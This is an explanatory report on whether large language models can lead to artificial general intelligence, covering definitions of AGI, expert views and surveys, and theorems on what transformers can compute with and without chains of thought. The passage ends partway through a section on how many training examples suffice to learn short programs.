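# Are large language models a dead end for AGI? What training can and cannot put into them

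## What does it mean to call large language models a dead end?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns to predict text and can then write it. ChatGPT and Claude run on LLMs. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine with the breadth of human intelligence. Several companies are trying to build one, mostly by making language models larger and training them in more ways, but some well-known researchers think this cannot work. A common reply starts from the mathematical result that a transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all of these models, can in principle carry out any computation a computer can, given enough room to write down its working. People who make this reply conclude that training could put any ability into a transformer. Whether they are right depends partly on what "language model", "AGI" and "dead end" mean, and people use all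 three terms loosely.

### How a language model works

A model reads and writes tokens, units such as a word or part of a word. The network turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. A transformer layer has two parts. The first, attention, lets each position draw on the lists at earlier positions, so that the numbers for "it" can take in information from the noun that "it" stands for. The second is a small network that transforms each position's list separately. After the last layer, the model uses the list at the final position to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Each run, called a forward pass, goes through the same number of layers whether the question is easy or hard. The model's context window is the text it can read as it produces the next token.

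The weights are the numbers that determine what the layers compute. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion of them and GPT-3 had 175 billion, according to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article on the news site Transformer. The weights start out random. In the first stage of training, the network works through an enormous body of text and at each point assigns a probability *p* to the token that actually comes next. The error is −log *p*, which is about 0.7 when *p* is 0.5 and about 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. Gradient descent calculates how a tiny change in each weight would affect the error, then moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. Repeating this step many times produces a base model, which is good at continuing text and has had no other training.

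Developers then train the base model further on examples of good answers. They also ask people which of its answers they prefer and make those more likely. Increasingly, they add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model attempts tasks with checkable results, such as writing programs or proofs, and training reinforces the attempts that pass an automatic check. Transformer reports that RLVR accounts for much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use, although most of what the models know still comes from the first stage. The weights don't change after training ends.

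Once trained, a current model usually writes a chain of thought before it answers, a series of intermediate tokens that it then reads back. Each forward pass can use what earlier passes wrote, so the model can use thousands of passes on a problem that one pass could not solve. Developers also turn trained models into agents by placing them inside a program that acts on their output. When the model writes a command, such as a web search or a piece of code, the program runs it and puts the result into the context window. The program can also save notes to files and replace older material with a summary when the window fills up. This lets a model with fixed weights work on a task for much longer than its context window would otherwise allow.

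### Which language model?

"LLM" can therefore mean either a base model trained only on text or a 2026 system that has also been trained on images and rewards and uses tools. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is the second kind. It can work on its own for days at tasks that span several occupations, and it has produced proofs that a computer can check, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), a commentary published on a Chinese business site.

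A model's test score can depend a good deal on the program around it. The Chinese commentator 吴 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, gives two scores for Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a test that puts a model in unfamiliar environments without telling it the rules or the goal. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard program supplied by ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, and 99.9% in OpenAI's own program. OpenAI's program let the model keep its hidden reasoning between requests and carried forward a compressed record of what it had already explored. Both results are real, but 吴 takes the lower figure to be closer to the model's own ability and the higher one to be that of a whole system built for the purpose.

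"LLM" here means any transformer that first learned to predict the next token of text, usually followed by further training with examples and rewards. An objection to base models, such as that they know the world only through text, may therefore not apply to a system with other training. Similarly, when an agent with tools does well, its score is weak evidence of what text prediction contributed.

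### Which AGI?

In this report, AGI means a system that can do and learn nearly all the cognitive work people can. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, similarly speaks of "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that such a standard is less general than it sounds, since it takes humans as the measure and leaves out physical tasks like walking. That is a fair complaint about the word "general", but most of the dispute is still about AGI in this sense.

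The answer also depends on how AGI is defined. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, so the test is output. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks and colleagues, requires the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" and measures it with tests that psychologists devised for people. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) reports that the systems of 2024 and 2025 failed to meet that standard, doing very well on tasks that depend on knowledge but badly on some basic functions, including long-term memory. François Chollet, the creator of the ARC tests, emphasizes how efficiently a system learns something new.

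Some definitions of AGI are extreme enough to almost settle the question by themselves. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google holds that AGI arrived with the early language models, because they could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. If so, LLMs are not a dead end. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who took up the term early, thinks that a truly intelligent system should not need to train on the whole internet, which excludes today's models whatever they achieve. Musser reports both views in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*.

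*OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) notes that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing for GPT-6 Astra with "Welcome to the AGI era", having earlier called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". ARC Prize said it was not claiming that the model was AGI. Astra fell short of the working definition at its release. According to figures 吴 collects, it scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, but 41.4% on AutomationBench, which is closer to ordinary office processes. Huxiu adds that Astra could handle tasks of up to 12 hours alone when the required success rate was 50%, but only up to 70 minutes when it was 80%. It could invent a useful notation for an unfamiliar environment, but it lost the notation when the task ended.

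### Which dead end?

People who call LLMs a dead end may be making any of three claims:

1. Scale alone will not reach AGI: larger models and more training of the present kind will fall short without some new idea.
2. No system built around an LLM will reach AGI, whatever developers add to it.
3. Work on LLMs does not even help anyone get to AGI, and may delay it.

Each claim is stronger than the one above it. If LLM work is no help at all, then no LLM-based system will reach AGI, and if no such system will, then neither will scale alone. But evidence that scale is not enough does not establish the stronger claims. AGI might need a new way of learning that developers can attach to an LLM. Or it might need a quite different core, which researchers find sooner by using language models to write code and run experiments.

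The best-known critics make different claims. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has made a claim about scale, saying that bigger LLMs will not be enough for human-level AI, as Transformer reports. He has also gone further. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports his view that the models are useful but will not lead to real intelligence. François Chollet made the strongest claim in 2024, when he said that "OpenAI basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years", a remark revisited in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026). Astra's later score on ARC-AGI-3, a test from the organisation Chollet co-founded, seems to count against his claim. It does not refute him, because nobody can observe what researchers would have found had the money and attention gone elsewhere. Ben Goertzel, another early champion of AGI, told Fast Company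 Middle East that the industry's bet on copying GPT is "a waste of resources" because the resulting models all do about the same thing. One could accept this complaint about duplication and still think that a single such effort was well worth making.

The main camps differ over what is missing. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in March 2026, "We don't see a wall." Dubach, in *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, takes him to mean that progress will come from longer reasoning and training on checkable rewards more than from ever larger pretraining. Hassabis gives about even odds that one or two big ideas are still missing. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, is building world models, networks that predict how a situation will change and what an action will do to it, because he thinks a child learns more from watching the world than a chatbot learns from all the text online. David Silver,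 who led reinforcement learning at DeepMind, has raised over $1 billion for systems that learn from their own trial and error. Like his teacher Rich Sutton, he believes intelligence comes from experience. Others, including Gary Marcus and former DeepMind scientist Yuan Cao, want to combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. Marcus grants that LLMs "have their place" but calls it delusional to think the current paradigm is close to AGI. Cao told Transformer that LLMs alone cannot produce truly new ideas, but he would keep the language model as one component, so his view doesn't support the claim that every LLM-based system must fail.

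### What AI researchers thought in early 2025

The most cited figure in this debate comes from a March 2025 panel report on the future of the field, published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. In the panel's survey of the society's community, 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. The wording covers every current approach, including LLMs, and concerns scaling them up, so the result bears on the weakest of the three claims. Gizmodo reported it under the headline *AI Experts Say We’re on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI*, which is much closer to the strongest claim.

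Gizmodo also gives the figure as 76% of 475 people, but the true base is probably smaller, because the 475 respondents to AAAI (2025) chose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% answered those on reasoning, and 31% answered those on AI with a physical body. About two thirds of the 475 gave a university as their main affiliation, 19% worked in corporate research, and around a fifth were students. The group was mostly academic, and those who answered on AGI presumably chose the topic because it interested them.

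RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) reports that 84% of respondents thought neural networks in general were not enough on their own to reach AGI. Among those who answered on reasoning, 61.8% estimated that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning that they work with explicit rules and logic.

The survey is good evidence of what this community believed at the time, but it deserves less weight as a forecast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that answers in expert surveys change substantially with the framing of the question, and that experts have no track record of predicting AGI in particular. The meaning of "current approaches" also changes over time. Models that reason at length before they answer had appeared only in 2024, and it is unclear whether the respondents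 would have counted the systems of late 2026 as the old approach scaled up or as a new one.

### What it takes to train an ability into a model

Opinion can only go so far, and the claim that "anything can be trained into" a transformer is more definite than anything in the survey. For training to give a model some ability, four conditions must hold:

1. Some setting of the weights represents the ability.
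2. The training method finds that setting, or one that does as well.
3. The data or the rewards carry the signal that the ability requires.
4. Somebody can pay the cost in computation, data and time.

An ability can meet one condition and fail another. Some setting of the weights would perfectly translate a language whose last speakers left only a few pages of writing, but those pages do not contain most of the vocabulary, so the third condition fails. Breaking a good modern cipher fails a different condition. Enough pairs of plain and coded messages may determine the secret key completely, but gradient descent improves by small steps, and no small step helps here because a key that is almost right decodes no better than one that is entirely wrong.

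Waymo's driving system, which is not an LLM, has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation, while the Transformer article's author needed 50 supervised hours to qualify for a licence. A company can gather that much experience for driving, but it could hardly do so for every job in which each attempt takes months or a mistake kills someone.

An architecture is universal if it can represent every function, or carry out every computation, in a stated class. A theorem that transformers are universal shows that suitable weights exist, which is the first condition. It does not show whether gradient descent will reach those weights, what the training data must contain, or how much training would cost.

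The theorem still removes one kind of objection, that no weights could represent some ability AGI needs. A proof of that would come close to the physical laws that explain why towers and hot-air balloons cannot reach the moon. Carlini, in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, points out that no such law exists for LLMs. The objections of LeCun and Sutton concern what a model can learn from text or from imitation, which falls under the third condition. Developers can try to meet these objections by changing the data and the rewards.

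Learning is harder to classify than the other abilities on the list. The working definition requires an AGI to be able to learn, but an LLM's weights stop changing when its training ends. For an LLM to meet that requirement, either training must give it a general ability to learn from its context window and notes, or developers must find a way to keep changing its weights while it is in use.

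## What can a transformer compute in principle?

Theorists have proved many results about which tasks a transformer can carry out with some setting of its weights. Which tasks are possible depends mainly on whether the model has to answer in a single forward pass or can write out its working first. It also depends on details that rarely come up in arguments about AGI, such as how many digits the network keeps when rounding numbers.

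### Approximating any continuous function

Yun, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2019), in *Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?*, answered their own question with a yes. Take sequences of exactly *n* tokens, each represented by *d* numbers, and keep all the numbers within a fixed range such as 0 to 1. Let *f* be any continuous function that turns such a sequence into another of the same size, where "continuous" means that a small enough change in the input changes the output only slightly. Then for any error ε above zero and any *p* from 1 upwards, there is a transformer *g* with

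(∫ ‖*f*(*X*) − *g*(*X*)‖^*p* d*X*)^(1/*p*) ≤ ε.

The integral adds up the error over all possible inputs, so *g* may still be badly wrong on a small share of them.

The proof in effect builds a lookup table. It cuts the space of inputs into small cubes of side δ and treats *f* as constant on each cube. The first layers round the input to the corner of its cube. Attention layers then give each token a number that depends on the whole sequence, so that "I" gets one number in "I am happy" and another in "I am Bob". The remaining layers map each of these numbers to the right output. Each layer is tiny, with two attention heads of size one and four hidden units, but the proof uses on the order of *n*(1/δ)^(*dn*) layers. With *n* = 10 tokens, *d* = 1 number per token and δ = 0.1, that is a hundred billion layers. With a hundred tokens it is about 10^102, more than the number of atoms in the observable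 universe. A cleverer construction would not help in general, because some continuous functions need about this many parameters.

Other researchers have since improved on parts of this. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (Abbasi and Hooshmand, 2025), a survey, reports that a single attention layer with one head is enough if the rest of the network is large, and that some versions of the theorem keep the error small on every input. It also reports that, in the worst case, a transformer may have to be excessively large even for smooth functions.

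Universal approximation is weak support for the claim that transformers can become AGI. Mathematicians had proved by 1991 that a plain network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function if it is wide enough, and nobody took this to mean that such networks would be intelligent. The theorem also applies only to inputs of a fixed length, so it doesn't show that one network could carry out a method that works at any length, as a person who has learned long addition can.

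### The limit on a single forward pass

To study inputs of every length, theorists compare transformers with circuits. A circuit takes in bits and passes them through gates. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and a majority gate if more than half are. A NOT gate turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of these gates can solve when the depth stays the same however long the input gets. The total number of gates may grow, but no faster than some polynomial in the input length *n*, such as *n*³.

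Depth limits how many steps can build on one another. A gate needs its inputs before it can produce an output, so a circuit of depth 10 can perform at most 10 steps in a row, even if millions of gates work side by side. Limited depth is enough for some substantial tasks, including multiplying large numbers and sorting a list. It is a problem when each step needs the result of the one before and the number of steps grows with the input.

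A forward pass has the same shape. A longer input gives each layer more positions to process in parallel but adds no layers. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes how the proof formalizes this likeness by replacing every calculation inside a layer with a small circuit and then joining the circuits together. Because the number of layers is fixed, so is the depth of the combined circuit. The circuit needs majority gates because attention averages over *n* positions. The proof assumes that the network stores each number using a number of bits proportional to log *n*. For 256,000 tokens, log *n* is about 18. If the number of bits does not grow with *n*, a forward pass falls into the smaller class AC⁰, whose circuits lack majority gates and provably cannot determine whether most of their input bits are 0 or 1.

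These limits hold for any weights, so training cannot remove them. It is less certain which tasks they exclude. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) lists tasks that lie outside TC⁰ if standard conjectures are right. Two examples are deciding whether a route leads from one point to another through a network of one-way streets, and following a machine that moves between a finite number of states as it reads its input. But nobody has proved these conjectures, or even that TC⁰ is smaller than P, the class of problems a computer can solve in a number of steps polynomial in *n*.

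Chen, Liang and Lin (2023), in *Transformer-Based Large Language Models Are Not General Learners*, used bounds of this kind to draw a far broader conclusion, that LLMs are not general learners and that breaking the limits will take architectures beyond the transformer. They treat an LLM as a universal circuit, which reads a task description and data and then carries out the task. They prove that a transformer of size polynomial in *n* cannot perform every basic operation on inputs whose length is a power of log *n*. They also prove that if its depth is constant and its precision is proportional to log *n*, it cannot faithfully execute prompts of complexity *n*. It can still memorise a polynomial number of cases, which they think may partly explain why LLMs do so well in practice.

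The title overstates the theorems. A limit much like the one on basic operations holds for every machine of that size, whatever its design, because there are 2^(2^*m*) different yes-or-no functions of *m* bits, and once *m* reaches (log *n*)², there are too few descriptions of polynomial length to give each function its own. The limit on prompts assumes constant depth, but a model that writes a chain of thought runs through all its layers again for every token. The theorems also concern what a network can represent rather than what it can learn, so "learners" is the wrong word in the title.

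### Writing the steps down

A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer. It has a tape divided into cells, each containing a symbol, and a head that is positioned over one cell at a time. The machine is always in one of a finite number of states. At each step, it reads the symbol under the head and uses a fixed table to look up what to write in the cell, which way to move the head and which state to enter, based on the symbol and its current state. Turing machines can compute anything an ordinary computer can, given enough tape and time.

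Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a transformer can simulate any Turing machine by writing one token for each step. The token records the state the machine enters, the symbol it writes and the direction the head moves. Before each step, the transformer uses the earlier tokens to compute which symbol is under the head, rather than storing the tape.

Suppose a machine starts at cell 0 and has taken three steps:

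| Step | Head at cell | Symbol written | Move | State entered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | right | A |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | right | B |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | left | A |

The tokens hold only the last three columns. To take step 4, the transformer first adds up the moves, +1 +1 −1 = 1, to find that the head is at cell 1. Attention then finds the most recent step at which the head was there, step 2. That step wrote a 0, so the cell contains a 0. If the head had never visited the cell, the cell would still hold its original symbol. Finally, the small network inside a layer applies the machine's table to state A and symbol 0 to produce the next token.

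Finding step 2 is the hard part, because attention computes averages and the construction needs sums. At position *i* in the text, the network can obtain the head's cell number *h* only as *h*/*i*, and *i* differs from one token to the next. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with what they call the layer-norm hash. The network can also compute 1/*i*, and the pair (*h*/*i*, 1/*i*) points in the same direction as (*h*, 1), whatever *i* is. Layer normalisation, an operation transformers already contain, rescales a vector to a standard length. When the network applies it to the vector (*h*/*i*, 1/*i*, −*h*/*i*, −1/*i*), the result depends only on *h*. If two tokens have the same *h*, the inner product of their rescaled vectors is exactly 1, and otherwise it is smaller. Attention scores are inner products, so the steps at which the head was at the right cell score highest. An extra term gives the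 latest of these steps the highest score.

What a transformer can compute therefore depends on how many tokens it can write before it answers:

| Intermediate tokens for an input of length *n* | What some transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | Only problems that need very little memory, about log *n* cells |
| About *n* | At least everything a Turing machine can do in about *n* steps |
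| Polynomial in *n* | Exactly the problems in P |
| No limit | Everything a Turing machine can compute |

A chain of thought of about log *n* tokens hardly helps. Kolaitis and Sengupta list a tighter bound for this case than the one in the table, and it keeps the transformer inside TC⁰. The simulation shows that polynomially many tokens are enough for any problem in P. Conversely, a Turing machine can carry out all the forward passes for *t* tokens in roughly *n*² + *t*² steps, so an ordinary computer can do anything in polynomial time that a transformer with a polynomial chain of thought can do.

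A polynomial number of steps can still be large. For the one-way streets problem, Merrill and Sabharwal's construction needs on the order of *n*² tokens, or about a million for an input of size 1,000. They note that running a large transformer for a polynomial number of passes is probably impractical.

### An example: five people changing places

Five people, A to E, sit in a row of five chairs and follow a long list of instructions for changing places. The task is to work out who sits where after the last instruction. They start as ABCDE. The first instruction is to swap chairs 1 and 2, which gives BACDE. Next, the person in chair 5 moves to chair 1 and the others shift along by one, which gives EBACD. Then chairs 2 and 4 swap, which gives ECABD. Mathematically, the task is to compose a list of permutations of five objects.

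This is easy with a chain of thought. There are only 120 ways to seat five people, so one token can stand for each. At every step the model reads the last order it wrote and the next instruction, then looks up the new order in a table of 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries. A list of 10,000 instructions takes about 10,000 tokens, and no step is harder than any other.

A transformer of fixed depth probably cannot compose permutations of five objects in one forward pass for lists of every length. In the 1980s David Barrington proved that this problem is as hard as any in NC¹, the class of problems solvable by circuits whose gates have at most two inputs and whose depth may grow in proportion to log *n*. If such a transformer could solve it, TC⁰ and NC¹ would be the same class, which most theorists do not believe. Permutations of four objects avoid this obstacle because, unlike those of five, they break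 down into simpler parts that a circuit of fixed depth can handle.

The impossibility result applies to lists of unlimited length, and a deep network can still handle very long ones because it doesn't have to process the instructions one by one. One group of layers can combine instructions 1 and 2 into a single rearrangement, 3 and 4 into another, and so on, all at the same time. The next group combines the results in pairs. Ten rounds are enough for 1,024 instructions, and twenty are enough for over a million. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, use this kind of pairwise combination to show that a transformer can simulate any finite-state machine in one pass if its depth grows with the logarithm of the input length.

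Some problems in P probably have no such shortcut. One example is deciding whether a set of if–then rules can all hold together when each rule may depend on the conclusions of others. Theorists believe that no circuit of very low depth can do this in general, even one somewhat deeper than NC¹ allows. If they are right, tasks like this require the intermediate steps.

### Softmax attention and rounding

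Merrill and Sabharwal's construction relies on hard attention, which puts all its weight on the positions with the highest score. Real models use softmax, which gives a position with score *s* a weight proportional to e^*s*, so every position gets some weight. Over a long text these small weights add up. If the right token has a score of 10 and all the others have 0, it receives 96% of the weight among a thousand tokens but only 2% among a million. For years it was therefore unclear whether softmax transformers could reliably look up a single cell as the tape grew.

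*Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by simulating a counter machine, which has no tape, only a few counters that it can raise, lower and compare with zero. Computer scientists have known since the 1960s that this is enough to compute whatever a Turing machine can. In the simulation, each token represents one of the machine's possible moves, such as "add 1 to the second counter and enter state 3". To find the value of a counter, the transformer only has to count how often each move has occurred. Attention is good at counting, which does not require singling out any particular token.

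But counting loses the order of the input, so "ab" and "ba" look alike. Jiang and colleagues restore the order with relative positional encodings, which adjust attention based on where one token is relative to another. The transformer can then turn any input into numbers for the counters to work on. The proof also multiplies all attention scores by log *n*. In the example above, a score of 2 then gives the right token a weight of *n*²/(*n*² + *n* − 1), which approaches 1 as the text grows.

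They also trained small transformers on arithmetic tasks such as recognising primes and checking products, with inputs of up to 100 tokens. For numbers in binary, the models with relative encodings scored 100% on inputs of up to 300 tokens. Without the encodings, accuracy beyond the training lengths was at most 0.4%. The general construction is impractically slow, though, because the number of tokens grows exponentially with the number of steps in the Turing machine's run, according to Brösamle and Eckstein. The construction therefore shows what a transformer can compute in principle, but not how a real model could do it.

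Turing completeness is a weak requirement, since a machine with only a few counters can meet it, and nobody expects such a machine to become an AGI. The theorem therefore does not make transformers look more promising than the many other designs that are also Turing complete.

Brösamle and Eckstein's transformer is closer to the models that companies run. It uses softmax and rounds its internal numbers coarsely, and its depth and width grow with the logarithm of the context length. It writes a number of tokens proportional to the number of Turing-machine steps, and finds the latest visit to a tape cell by binary search, using about one layer per stage. They calculate that the common 16-bit format bfloat16 would suffice for contexts of around 10^38 tokens. Rounding can break the earlier constructions on short texts even at 32 bits.

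They also analyse a chain of thought in which the model occasionally writes a summary and continues from that alone. When the model simulates a Turing machine, the summary consists of the tape, the state and the position of the head. The context window then has to be only as large as the machine's memory, however long the calculation lasts, and this can make it far smaller. Agent programs do something similar when they compress old material.

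Brösamle and Eckstein tested whether trained models behave as the theory predicts. They taught small transformers to solve hard Sudokus by imitating a standard search procedure. A six-layer model with an ordinary chain of thought, trained on puzzles that took up to 16,384 tokens, began to fail well short of that length. Adding two layers fixed this, while more precise arithmetic made almost no difference, as their theorems had suggested. A twelve-layer model that wrote summaries was trained only on puzzles that took up to 4,096 tokens. It solved 99.96% of a sample of 10,000 test puzzles, and 92 of the 100 hardest, which took between one million and nine million tokens each. It was helped by being taught a method that people had worked out, and by the fact that harder Sudokus need no more memory. Even so, the result shows that a small trained transformer can carry out a very long computation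 almost without error.

### Prompts as programs, and agents with memory

The theorems described so far use a different transformer for each Turing machine, whereas companies train one model and give it different prompts. *Ask, and It Shall Be Given* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a single transformer of finite size can compute any computable function when given the right prompt, and that the same prompt works for inputs of any length. The prompt is a program in a very simple language, with instructions such as "move one cell left on tape A" or "if this cell is 0, go to instruction 12". The network executes the program and uses its chain of thought to record what it has done. A Turing-machine calculation of *t* steps takes about *t* log *t* tokens, which is only a factor of about log *t* more than the number of steps.

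The construction assumes hard attention and exact arithmetic, and its weights are unrelated to those of GPT or Claude. It still shows that fixed weights need not limit a model to a fixed list of functions, just as a computer can run new software on the same processor. But the prompt has to contain the program. If nobody knows how to do a task, the theorem guarantees that a suitable prompt exists but doesn't provide a way to find it.

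*On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion, proving that no single transformer with fixed precision can be Turing-complete on inputs of unlimited length. Sums of the form 1 + 1 + 1 + … all have different answers, but past some length, rounding makes the network treat two of them the same way, so it gets at least one wrong. Unlimited precision would not fully solve the problem. In a network with *L* layers, the effect of changing one token in a text of length *n* shrinks as *n* grows, at least as fast as a constant times (ln *n*)^(*L*−1)/*n*. When a single digit changes the answer, as it can in arithmetic, the network therefore cannot keep a fixed margin between the right next token and the runner-up as texts get longer.

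This appears to contradict the title of Jiang and colleagues' paper, but the two papers make different assumptions. Qiao and colleagues' bound on the effect of one token depends on attention scores staying within fixed limits, whereas Jiang and colleagues' construction multiplies the scores by log *n* and needs precision that grows with the length of the calculation. Small changes to the design can matter even more in other cases. Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues (2026), in *Encoder–Decoder Transformers*, found that the original two-part transformer, with fixed precision and no information about position, eventually loops if its output never ends.

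Qiao and colleagues then show that their negative result does not apply to an agent with a memory outside the network. One transformer reads the memory and decides what to do next, another carries out one small operation, and a simple program writes the result back. Each pass through this loop corresponds to one step of a Turing machine, and neither transformer needs precision that depends on the length of the input. This works because a Turing machine is a finite table attached to an unlimited tape, and the transformers only have to stand in for the table.

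The loop also helped real models. Qiao and colleagues gave three LLMs 1,300 arithmetic expressions with between 1 and 30 operators. Each model either answered in a single response, with written reasoning allowed, or worked as an agent that picked one operation, computed it and replaced it with the result in the stored expression. At 30 operators, the agent beat the single response by 23 percentage points for Llama3.1-8B, 18 for Qwen3-8B and 35 for GLM4.5-air. On short expressions the agent sometimes did worse, because each extra call could introduce a mistake. The tools did no arithmetic for the models, so the gain came from dividing the work and storing the results reliably.

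### What the theorems still leave out

Every real context window is limited, and with a finite vocabulary only finitely many texts fit into it. A model without outside memory is therefore, strictly speaking, a finite-state machine and not Turing-complete. The same is true of a laptop, whose memory is also finite, but people still find it useful to think of laptops as general-purpose computers. The transformer's limit is much tighter, though. If each step of a simulation takes one token, a window of 256,000 tokens has room for fewer than 256,000 steps, which an ordinary processor completes in a fraction of a millisecond. Summaries and external files remove most of this limit, but each step still requires a forward pass through the whole network, so an LLM that needs a long exact calculation does better to write a program and run it.

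The constructions also assume that the model always writes the most probable token and that this token is always right. Deployed models usually choose among likely tokens at random, and they make mistakes. If each token had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, a calculation of 10,000 tokens would be free of errors only 37% of the time, and one of 100,000 tokens almost never. A model that checks its work can do much better, but it has to recognise its own errors, which none of these simulations has to do.

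Finally, most of these proofs construct the weights directly and do not address training. Merrill and Sabharwal note that their simulation does not imply that a transformer can learn to use intermediate steps well. Jiang and colleagues prove that an idealised learning procedure will find a transformer that handles inputs of every length, if the procedure favours simple transformers and is given the correct intermediate steps for all inputs up to a large enough length. Gradient descent has no such guarantee. Eran Malach has proved another theorem about learning, under rather different assumptions about what the training data contain.

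## Does it follow that anything can be trained into a language model?

The theorems about what transformers can compute do not mention AGI. To get from them to the claim that training could put any ability into an LLM, one has to add an assumption about minds and another about training. In its strongest form, the argument goes like this:

1. Some computer program could do all the cognitive work that people do, including learning.
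2. With suitable weights, enough memory and enough intermediate tokens, a transformer can run any program.
3. Therefore, some setting of a transformer's weights would produce an AGI.
4. If some weights produce an ability, training on the right data will find them, or others that do as well.
5. Therefore, training can turn a transformer into an AGI.

The two statements above do imply that suitable weights exist. That training will find those weights is a separate claim, which the universality theorems do not support. The difference is easy to miss in, for example, a blog post from MIT's Poggio Lab, which metaphorically calls gradient descent "the programmer" and then cites a proof that networks with attention can solve any problem an ordinary computer can. The proof concerns what weights can do and does not show that gradient descent will find them. Theorists usually treat the two questions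 separately, as Zhao (2026) does in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a book-length account of deep learning theory.

The assumption about minds is more widely shared. The Church–Turing thesis holds that a Turing machine can carry out any step-by-step procedure, and this assumption adds that thinking is such a procedure. The physicist Roger Penrose has argued that human mathematical insight is not a step-by-step procedure. But LeCun and Silver could hardly object to the assumption for Penrose's reason, since they also hope to build intelligent machines out of ordinary computers.

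### What the argument rules out

Most universality theorems concern transformers whose weights a theorist has designed. In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024), Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini showed that an existing model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, could act as a general-purpose computer. They used a Lag system, a simple model of computation from 1963 that consists of a string of symbols and a list of rules. At each step, the system applies the rule that matches the first two symbols, which adds one or two symbols to the end of the string, and then deletes the first symbol.

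Schuurmans and his colleagues constructed a Lag system with 2,027 rules that simulates a universal Turing machine, which can run any program. They then found a single prompt that made Gemini apply these rules, and checked that it applied all 2,027 correctly. Because the model was set to always give the same output for the same input, and every step of a calculation uses one of the 2,027 rules, this check covers calculations of any length.

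In *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) did the same for Meta's Llama 4 with a Lag system of 1,857 rules. Other researchers had reported that LLMs cannot plan, reason logically or correct their own mistakes. Lewandowski and colleagues reply that inherent computational limits cannot cause these failures, because the models are universal computers.

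Those who argue from universality are right about inherent limits. Anyone who says that the transformer architecture forbids general intelligence, for instance because each forward pass has a fixed number of layers, has to explain why a model that can run any program could not run an intelligent one. But universality does not answer a critic who claims only that models trained in the usual way do not learn to plan reliably. Gemini 1.5 Pro was already universal in 2024 and was far from AGI, so a model can be universal without being generally intelligent.

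### What "anything" can mean

A language model cannot learn literally every function. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights stores 1.6 × 10^13 bits, so its weights have 2^(1.6 × 10^13) possible settings. If the model always writes its most probable token, each setting computes one function. An input of 44 bits, which is less than six letters of ordinary text, has 2^44 possible values, or about 1.76 × 10^13. A function can answer yes or no to each of these inputs independently, so there are 2^(1.76 × 10^13) such yes-or-no functions. They outnumber the settings by so much that almost none of them has a setting that computes it.

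A chain of thought does not change this, because the weights and the input together determine every token the model writes. A file of notes could supply the missing bits, but somebody would first have to write them in the file.

This limit is no objection to AGI, because people cannot memorise 17.6 trillion unrelated answers either. But it does restrict "anything" to what follows from a rule much shorter than the full list of answers. For example, 44 bits can hold two numbers of up to about four million. A table showing whether the middle digit of the product is odd for every such pair would need 17.6 trillion entries, while the rules of long multiplication give the same answers and fit on a page.

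*A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) considers every function that some program of length at most *S* can compute in at most *T* steps. *T* is usually far larger than *S*, since a short program can repeat its instructions billions of times. The paper argues that the number of examples a learner needs should depend on *S* and hardly at all on *T*.

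A standard calculation shows why this is possible. Suppose a learner knows that some program of at most *S* bits is correct, and picks any program of that length that agrees with all *m* examples in its data. A bad program, meaning one that is wrong on more than a share ε of inputs, agrees with *m* random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^*m*, which is no more than e^(−ε*m*). There are fewer than 2^(*S*+1) programs in total. The chance that any bad program passes is therefore below δ if

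*m* ≥ ((*S* + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

For a program of 1,000 bytes, or 8,000 bits, with ε and δ both at 1%, about 555,000 examples are enough. The number is the same whether the program runs for a thousand steps or a trillion.

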